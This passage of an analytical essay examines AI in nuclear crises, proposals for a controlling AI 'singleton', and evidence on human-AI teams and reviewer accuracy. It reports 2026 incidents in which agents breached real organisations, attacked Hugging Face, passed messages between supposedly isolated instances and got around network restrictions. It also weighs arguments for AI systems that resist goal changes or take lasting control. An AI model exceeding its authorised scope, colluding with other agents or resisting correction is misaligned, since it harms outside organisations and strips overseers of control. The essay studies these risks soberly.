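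In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides chose their actions simultaneously, and each could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, the exception being a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but the simulation escalated it to full nuclear war because it occasionally made actions more extreme to represent accidents. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

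In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. But each model recommended using them in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

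Part of the difference between 95% and 2% comes from repetition. One of Payne's games involved about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed. Payne's leaders had territory to win and a rival to beat, and some of their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no game to win. Neither percentage estimates how likely an AI system would be to start a nuclear war.

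### How stable the models' choices are

AI models often gave different answers to the same question. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent models were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent but also recommended nuclear use most often. Models that were restrained in a crisis were also not always restrained on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

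The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because countries have different military doctrines, and some plan to threaten nuclear use early.

Deadlines may be more of a problem for emergency use. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in Payne's games without a deadline, and every time in games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios. Still, emergencies are the main reason for letting a model act alone, and a test with unlimited time would be a poor guide to how it would act with ten minutes left.

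In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that such findings have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57% and reduced nuclear actions to zero. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%.

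These simple changes had large effects, which suggests that anyone using a model for military planning should at least try them. The results are weaker support for letting a model act alone. Elbaum and Panter ran each version only ten times, and ten runs without a nuclear action are compatible with a true rate of one run in four. The nations still became more hostile over the 14 days. If one added instruction can make a model this much less aggressive, a careless or malicious instruction could presumably do the opposite.

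### How people compare

Human leaders also escalate, so the models' behaviour should be compared with that of people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national-security experts into 48 teams that advised a fictional US president during a clash with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In separate games, three OpenAI models simulated teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Some of the differences were towards less violence. For example, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But two of the three were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets.

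The simulated teams' choices did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues described the members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the teams' discussions were implausibly polite. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when given the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

Newer models have not clearly come closer to human choices. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. This fell to between 16% and 33% in the second round, which only three of the exercises had. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about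 17% to 33% of the time. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, although the models' stated reasons were mainly stability and cooperation.

The experiments show that models decide differently from people in some crises, but they can't show which would do better in a real one. A model that disagrees with students may still be right, and even the experts in Lamparth's study were playing a game that its designers had built to have no best answer. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne had any human answers for comparison.

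### What a wargame leaves out

Nobody dies in a simulation, whether the players are people or models. Payne suggests that people have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly out of fear, which a model may not share. He also points out that eighty years is a short record, and that people may not have faced enough pressure yet. If so, comparing the models with a supposedly firm human taboo overstates human restraint.

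The designers also decide what the players can do. A real leader could consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options. The models did so in 19% of answers on escalation and more than half of those on arms control. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models suggested across all topics included anything nuclear. Many combined two options or added a condition, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve, so multiple-choice tests could make the models seem less nuanced than they are.

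Finally, the results apply to particular versions of models, which companies replace every few months. An army would also add its own instructions, documents and software, any of which could change the model's behaviour. Wargames are useful for finding serious failures and their apparent triggers, but they can't provide an error rate like the one that justifies trusting TCAS, because nobody has a set of real nuclear crises to test against.

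### Promises about nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, according to a news report cited in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to require human control by law.

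These are mostly political statements, and no treaty binds all nine states to them. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government is unlikely to show a rival the software that controls its weapons, and it could change that software after an inspection.

A promise to keep a person in charge of the launch decision may also leave out the people whose judgement matters most. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, not to launch missiles. A country could automate that job while its president kept the sole power to launch. The president would then have a few minutes to choose a response based on a machine's warning and perhaps a machine's list of options. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further than most statements by promising human involvement in all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying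 it out. Other governments could easily adopt that wording.

A serious argument for automating retaliation is that it could give leaders time to check whether a warning is false. A leader who fears losing the ability to strike back has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives, but would have less reason to hurry if retaliation were guaranteed. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose in the 1980s, although by most accounts a small crew in a bunker kept the final decision. Payne also cites research suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. But submarines that can survive a first strike give leaders much the same reassurance, and a crew can still decline to fire if the warning turns out to be false.

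### Putting one system in charge

Some writers have considered giving an advanced AI system lasting authority over many decisions instead of one. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine much more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. It would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The proposal depends on this condition, which is easy to overlook.

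In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a single agency that makes the world's highest-level decisions and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and Bostrom thinks it could turn out well or badly.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more specific proposal in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His "AI nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would have access to surveillance systems and robots around the world. It would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would help end disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence or doing things that most people would oppose.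 Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI system.

The case for an AI system that acts without a human decision is strongest where a single failure could be fatal. If a small group could one day build a pathogen able to kill most of humanity, two hundred governments would each have to prevent this every year, and everyone's safety would depend on the least careful one. A single AI system could apply the same rules everywhere and respond within minutes. It would face no elections or rivals, and no country could leave the work to others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade, which would make it even harder for human institutions to keep up.

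Its supporters can accept that creating such a system would be very dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the system had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe but would otherwise remove all other catastrophic risk, which is 0.2% a year. Without the system, the accumulated risk would reach 10% after about 53 years and keep rising. On these assumptions, anyone who cares about the next few centuries should prefer to hand over control eventually.

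This argument doesn't require an immediate handover. Waiting ten years would add a risk of about 2%. If researchers used the time to halve the danger of the handover to 5%, the total risk would be about 7% instead of 10%. But if the yearly risk without the system were 1%, waiting would raise the total to about 14%, and an immediate handover would be safer. The argument depends on how dangerous the world is without the system and how quickly research could make the system safer, and nobody has a good estimate of either. It also assumes that better human institutions couldn't reduce the yearly risk, though the ozone treaty is some evidence that they could.

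A more modest version of the idea is to concentrate on building advanced AI safely and let it handle the other problems later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but give several reasons not to rely on it for all of them. Some dangers may arrive before the AI systems that could solve them. For example, a small group might use early advanced AI to seize power. Some opportunities may also close early. Countries could more easily agree to share power or the resources of space while none of them knows who will be ahead, because the leader would have less reason to agree once it was sure of winning. Institutions also take years to build, so people who waited for an AI system's advice might receive it too late to use.

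### Agents outside their limits

In 2026, several AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, accessed real organisations' computers without permission. These incidents provide some evidence of how reliably present-day AI stays within its instructions.

The largest case began as a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An independent investigation by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded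 that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests since April. The tests had been set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. That month an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

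Newer models may not be safer in this respect. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes fully simulated tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with some safeguards switched off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this is less damning than it sounds, because most of these agents were taking tests that told them to hack, people had introduced faults into some of the tests, and nobody has shown that the agents were seeking power. We also cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many similar tests ended uneventfully. But a system that managed global risks would have to work even if people made mistakes when setting it up. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents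 as the likely attackers. A week might be far too long if an AI system had wrongly shut down a power grid or closed a country's ports.

The Hugging Face attack also shows a weakness in using many AI systems to monitor one another. About 58% of the agents joined in, and agents that exchange messages and have similar training are hardly independent judges of each other's behaviour.

### Trust, reversal and consent

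No one can currently check whether a machine meets Good's condition that it be docile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* states that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Behaving well in tests is weak evidence, because a model that behaves well in one setting can behave badly in another, as GPT-5.2 did when Payne's games had deadlines. Testing how a system would behave with authority over the whole world would require first giving it that authority.

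Courts, elections and rival governments limit the damage a bad president can do, whereas a singleton by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Supporters of a singleton therefore need more than the reply that nobody can verify a president's goals either. A better reply is that authority could grow in steps, starting with small and reversible decisions. This would catch ordinary unreliability like that seen in the 2026 incidents. It would be less useful against a system that behaved well only until it had enough power, and a good record on small decisions would be weak evidence of how a system would handle rare ones.

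Mistakes could also be permanent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions of loss of control. The International AI Safety Report describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and a European code of practice includes losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Goertzel's nanny would probably meet the European definition even if it worked perfectly, because its designers would have built it to resist changes to its goals, though it would be open to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood those goals.

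Goertzel addresses permanence with the 200-year limit, but only the system itself could enforce it. People could enforce a limit themselves if they maintained their own trained officials, working infrastructure and enough force to take over. They would also need to practise using them, since Barrett and colleagues note that control can disappear passively when people stop exercising real oversight. This seems the most sensible form of the proposal, but it gives up part of a singleton's appeal, because a system that people can remove has rivals again, and those people may disagree about when to remove it.

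Even a reliable and removable system would need a right to rule. Its supporters could seek consent through a worldwide vote and point out that democracies already give considerable power to unelected central banks and courts. But those bodies have limited tasks, and elected legislators can usually change their powers or replace their members. A worldwide vote would also exclude everyone born later, leaving only the first of about eight generations in Goertzel's 200 years able to vote on whether to begin. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can usually amend them.

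## When people and AI systems judge better together

An AI system that needs a person's approval has far less power than a singleton, and many rules for AI rely on such a person. Human approval may make a decision more legitimate, but it makes the decision more accurate only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Across many experiments, people usually did better with an AI system's help than without it, but the two together often did worse than the AI system alone.

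### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose epidemiologists alone classify 70% of disease clusters correctly, an AI system alone classifies 90%, and epidemiologists who see the system's answers classify 85%. This is augmentation, meaning that people do better with AI than without it. It would be synergy only if the epidemiologists using the system also did better than the system alone, which here means classifying more than 90% correctly.

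An agency that has only epidemiologists should look at augmentation when considering whether to buy the system. If the law requires a person to make the decision, augmentation may be all that matters. But an agency that keeps a person in the process for accuracy is relying on synergy, and in this example that would be a mistake.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of ten. To combine them, researchers convert each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

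*g* = *J* × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The factor *J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If 20 people with AI average 75 points, 20 people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *g* is about 0.49. With bell-shaped scores, a *g* of 0.5 means the average person in the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. A negative *g* means group 1 did worse.

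### What two meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combined cases where people were better than the AI system, in which the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), with cases where the AI system was better, in which the combination did worse than the system alone (*g* = −0.54). For example, one team used the same experimental design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI system with 73%, and the two together with 69%. For identifying birds in photographs, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest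 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

Combinations of people and AI systems also did worse on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), than on creative tasks such as writing (*g* = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

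Most of those AI systems were simple by current standards. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results could be used to test for synergy, because most experimenters had not measured the AI system alone. In those results, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

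Part of that shortfall comes from the method. Each experiment compares the combination with whichever scored higher, people alone or AI alone, and the higher of two noisy scores is partly due to luck. But this would lower *g* by only about 0.08 if people and AI were equally good and each group had 50 members. Dropping the experiments with the most unusual results reduced the shortfall to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

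The update gives less support to the 2024 finding that combining people and AI brings large gains where people are stronger. People with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI system was stronger, but not where people were stronger. Where people are stronger, synergy means beating people alone, so the newer experiments apparently did not show the large gains that the older ones did.

Augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031) were both greater where people and AI systems divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with more augmentation, but this may only be because they lead people to accept more of a stronger system's answers.

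Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and features tend to occur together. For example, researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide. Results also varied widely. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 90% for both augmentation and synergy, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular agency and system.

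AI agents also did nearly all the work of the update, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage and treat this as a sanity check. A second AI system, from a different company, checked the numbers from another 30 papers and found no mistakes. Even if that check was perfect, the numbers from nearly 10% of papers could still contain mistakes, and two AI systems could easily misread a paper in the same way. However, the main findings closely match those people obtained by hand in 2024, so only a fairly systematic error would overturn them.

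### When a reviewer makes the answers worse

Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 disease clusters as dangerous or harmless and gets 900 right. A reviewer then checks them all. She corrects 60 of the system's 100 errors but also overrides 72 of its 900 right answers. That leaves 900 + 60 − 72 = 888 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8%.

More generally, let *e* be the AI system's error rate, so that its accuracy is 1 − *e*. Let *c* be the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. Out of *N* cases, she corrects *ceN* and spoils *w*(1 − *e*)*N*. She therefore improves accuracy only if

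*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*).

Here *ce* is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and *w*(1 − *e*) is 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. She would break even if she overrode about 6.7% of the right answers instead of 8%.

The rule becomes much harder to satisfy as AI systems improve. The table shows what would happen if the same reviewer, with the same *c* and *w*, checked 1,000 answers from systems of different quality.

| AI system's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Accuracy after review |
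|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 of 200 | 64 of 800 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 60 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 88.8% |
| 99% | 6 of 10 | 79 of 990 | 91.7% |

The hypothetical reviewer makes the weakest system more accurate but the best one much less accurate. A real reviewer would probably override a better system less often, but to break even with the best one, she could change only six of its 990 right answers to wrong ones. This fits the 2024 finding that combinations of people and AI systems lost accuracy where the AI system was stronger.

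Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people were right where Claude Sonnet was wrong, and the reverse, on 3,957 questions. These included whether a model was being deceptive and whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The 416 raters do AI-related tasks online, and the majority answer of three raters counted as the human answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. Replacing every Sonnet answer with the human one would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

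Other raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They made fewer mistakes than unaided raters where Sonnet was right, but they also corrected fewer of its errors, 20.6% instead of 36.7%. Their overall accuracy of 61.7% was close to that of unaided raters, so it does not reflect how much less they contributed. The danger is clearer for detailed plans that were unsafe, where unaided raters judged 89.7% correctly, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's suggestions. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove cause and effect. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using AI to help people supervise AI.

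### Accepting wrong answers

One likely reason for the fall in corrections is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

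According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because readers may treat a real product differently after working with it for a while. Taib, Partridge and colleagues used a commercial product in a smaller study, *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, with AI support only the second time.

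AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI system missed a cancer, readers' correct detections fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less carefully at those images. False alarms did less harm. When the system flagged a healthy patient, readers cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they worked alone. These numbers are rough because the study had only ten readers and the AI round always came second. But they suggest that an AI system's misses can mislead people more than its false alarms do, which is worrying for any system used to detect rare dangers.

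Experience sometimes fully protects people from an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors looked for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI system had wrongly flagged a normal vessel, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI, though that was only 19 of 30 readings.

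Improving the AI system can make automation bias worse. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality system read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. In terms of the rule, a better system has a lower *e*, but it may also lower *c* because its users stop looking for errors.

### Rejecting right answers

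People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2024 experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 scored much higher on its own. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), people may reject an otherwise accurate AI system after seeing it make one obvious mistake. An AI system can make a mistake that no competent person would make and still be right far more often than its user. The reaction is understandable, because such a mistake is a good reason to doubt a human colleague, but it is a weaker reason to doubt an AI system.

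Training people to be more sceptical could reduce automation bias but increase unwarranted distrust, because sceptical reviewers may override more of the system's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. To improve accuracy reliably, they have to get better at telling the two apart.

### Errors that people and AI share

A reviewer can't correct an error that she would have made herself. In the Sonnet comparison, people and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%.

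*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows that if two judges are each right 80% of the time, no method that combines their answers by confidence can beat both of them unless the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. This limit becomes stricter as the judges improve. The errors of nearly perfect judges must be almost uncorrelated, because each judge makes few errors for the other to correct.

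A model's errors are less like people's than like another model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and 0.60 between those of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. This is one of the better arguments for keeping people involved even when they are less accurate, because a second AI system may be more accurate than a person but less likely to catch the first system's mistakes.

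It seems hard to deliberately make AI systems err differently from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to do this in forecasting by instructing models to disagree with people, correct for human errors or use other information. The correlation between human and AI errors turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks.

Shared information can also mislead people about how much they know. Suppose an official reads a news report and thinks there is an 80% chance that an outbreak is dangerous. An AI system that has read the same report also answers 80%. If she considered the danger a toss-up beforehand and treats the two judgements as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and become 94% sure, even though the system's answer added no new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*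 (2026) models this mistake, known as correlation neglect. The more a person's information overlaps with the system's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together judge better than either alone. If the system is weaker than that, it does more harm than good, and if it is stronger, it is better to leave the person out.

### How well an AI system signals doubt

A reviewer would have an easier job if the AI system reported high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

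Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with a number called AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) had 110 people watch moving dots for three seconds and judge which of four colours was the most common. Each person was paired with one of five simulated AI systems. People answered, saw the system's answer and confidence, and could then change their answers.

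| AI system's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Of the five systems, the least accurate helped people more than three of the others did. People using it reached 78% accuracy, far above what either achieved alone, which is strong synergy. An agency that chose a system only for its accuracy could therefore pick one that helps people less.

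Real systems fall well short of 0.99. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Rescaling stated confidence can fix general overconfidence, but it did not reliably help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This may explain why displaying confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

Weak signals also limit software that chooses between a human answer and an AI answer. Someone who always knew which to pick would have scored 78.0% in the Sonnet comparison, more than 12 points above Sonnet alone. Shi's team tried 260 set-ups for automating this choice. Even when they used hindsight to pick the best method for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. People clearly know things that the models don't, but nobody yet has a dependable way to tell when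 they do.

### Dividing the work

People and AI systems may do better to divide the work than to each give a complete answer, since it is so hard to choose between the two answers. In a disease investigation, software could compare genetic sequences and scan thousands of reports while epidemiologists called the hospital and interviewed the patient's family. Even if the software were better at interpreting evidence, the epidemiologists would have evidence to add, just as Petrov had evidence that the satellite system did not use.

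There is still little direct evidence for this. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI systems separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was not significant. The 2026 association is more encouraging but doesn't establish cause.

A planned division of labour can also fail in practice. In another part of Shi's study, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to a person. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were again reviewing its work.

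Shi and colleagues suggest two other designs. One shows people the evidence an AI system has found but not its verdict, which helped people better judge how much to trust the system in earlier research on fact-checking. The other asks people for their own judgement before showing them the system's. Both designs keep reviewers from simply copying the answer, but neither saves them much time. Reviewers' time is already scarce, so an agency would probably have to reserve these designs for its most dangerous decisions.

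### Why a veto can be worth its errors

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let *L* be the harm from leaving an AI error in place and *K* the harm from overriding a right answer. Review is then worthwhile, apart from its own cost, if

*ceL* > *w*(1 − *e*)*K*.

The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 90% to 88.8% corrected 60 errors and introduced 72 new ones. She still does more good than harm if leaving an error in place is more than 1.2 times as bad as a wrong override. For catastrophic risks, it could be thousands of times as bad.

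In practice a reviewer may be able to stop an action but not start one. Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 proposed laboratory experiments and approves 950, of which five are dangerous. A reviewer then blocks three of the dangerous experiments and 47 of the safe ones. Her vetoes make the decisions 4.4 percentage points less accurate. But if each dangerous experiment had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed a million people, they also prevent 3,000 expected deaths. Almost any sensible weighting of those deaths against 47 needless refusals would favour keeping her.

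An institution may find it hard to keep such a reviewer. Only three of her 50 vetoes were justified, and nobody will see the pandemics they prevented, while the 47 other groups of scientists she blocked have a legitimate complaint. An institution that graded her on accuracy would remove her. Institutions could reduce the friction by treating a veto as a request for a second opinion instead of a final refusal, if waiting is safe.

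A veto helps only if wrongly stopping an action is safer than wrongly allowing it. If the same reviewer could block quarantine orders, a wrong veto might let an epidemic spread, and *K* would be the catastrophic loss. The veto would have to satisfy a much stricter condition than the one for accuracy. It makes sense to require both a person and a machine to agree that an attack is real before a nuclear launch, because the worst mistake is to launch on a false alarm. For outbreak alerts, where missing an outbreak is the worst mistake, it makes more sense to let either one raise the alarm.

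Letting either a person or an AI system raise the alarm works much better if people judge each case before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous outbreaks and analysts behave like the readers in the British breast-screening study. If the analysts judged each case first, they would miss 29% of the outbreaks the monitor missed, so 2.9% of all dangerous outbreaks would escape both. If they first saw that the monitor had raised no alarm, they would miss 61%, and 6.1% would escape both, about twice as many.

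### From the laboratory to rare disasters

In most of these experiments, errors were common and the stakes were low. The radiologists in the made-up AI test faced a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, and two-thirds of the cases in the eye-tracking study were cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to study how such artificial rates affect radiologists. According to Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard specialist in visual search quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), about 0.4% of patients in ordinary North American screening have the disease, and people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who watches for pandemics is looking for something rarer still, so the laboratory figures for automation bias could well understate the problem.

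The other big difference is feedback. In the experiment with the dots, people learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out how far to trust the system's confidence. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people need such feedback to tell an AI system's strengths from its weaknesses. Forecasters in contests get it within weeks or months, but only for fairly ordinary events. If one cluster in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer checks 2,000 a year, she will see a dangerous one about once every five years, and she may not learn what the software got wrong until much later. Of the laboratory results, the large gains from good confidence signals therefore probably carry over least well. The signals may also be unreliable for a pathogen unlike anything in the system's training data.

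The override rule still applies to rare disasters, since it is only arithmetic, but nobody knows *c*, *w* or *e* for them. An agency could estimate *w* from everyday work, because wrong overrides of harmless cases are common enough to count. To estimate *c*, it could plant known errors among the AI system's answers, as Margondai and colleagues suggest, and count how many the reviewers catch. Twenty planted cases a year would make dangerous clusters about a hundred times as common in the reviewer's work, which should help keep her alert, and would give her regular feedback.

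Twenty cases would measure her detection rate only roughly. If she really caught 60% of such errors, chance alone could easily produce any result from 40% to 80% in a given year, although five years of tests would narrow this to about ten points either way. Someone also has to invent the planted errors, so they would show only how well she catches mistakes her agency has already thought of. A new pathogen might lead to a mistake that the agency hasn't anticipated.

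## AI tools for negotiation, deliberation and verification

Two rival countries might both know exactly how dangerous a technology is and develop it anyway, because each would be worse off if it held back alone. Better forecasts, or reviewers who caught every error, would not change that. The countries need a way to reach an agreement and to know that the other side is keeping it, and some researchers hope that AI systems can help with both.

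### When each side gains by cheating

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree to limit work on a dangerous technology, and each can either keep to the limit or secretly break it. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping the limit. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both cheat and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

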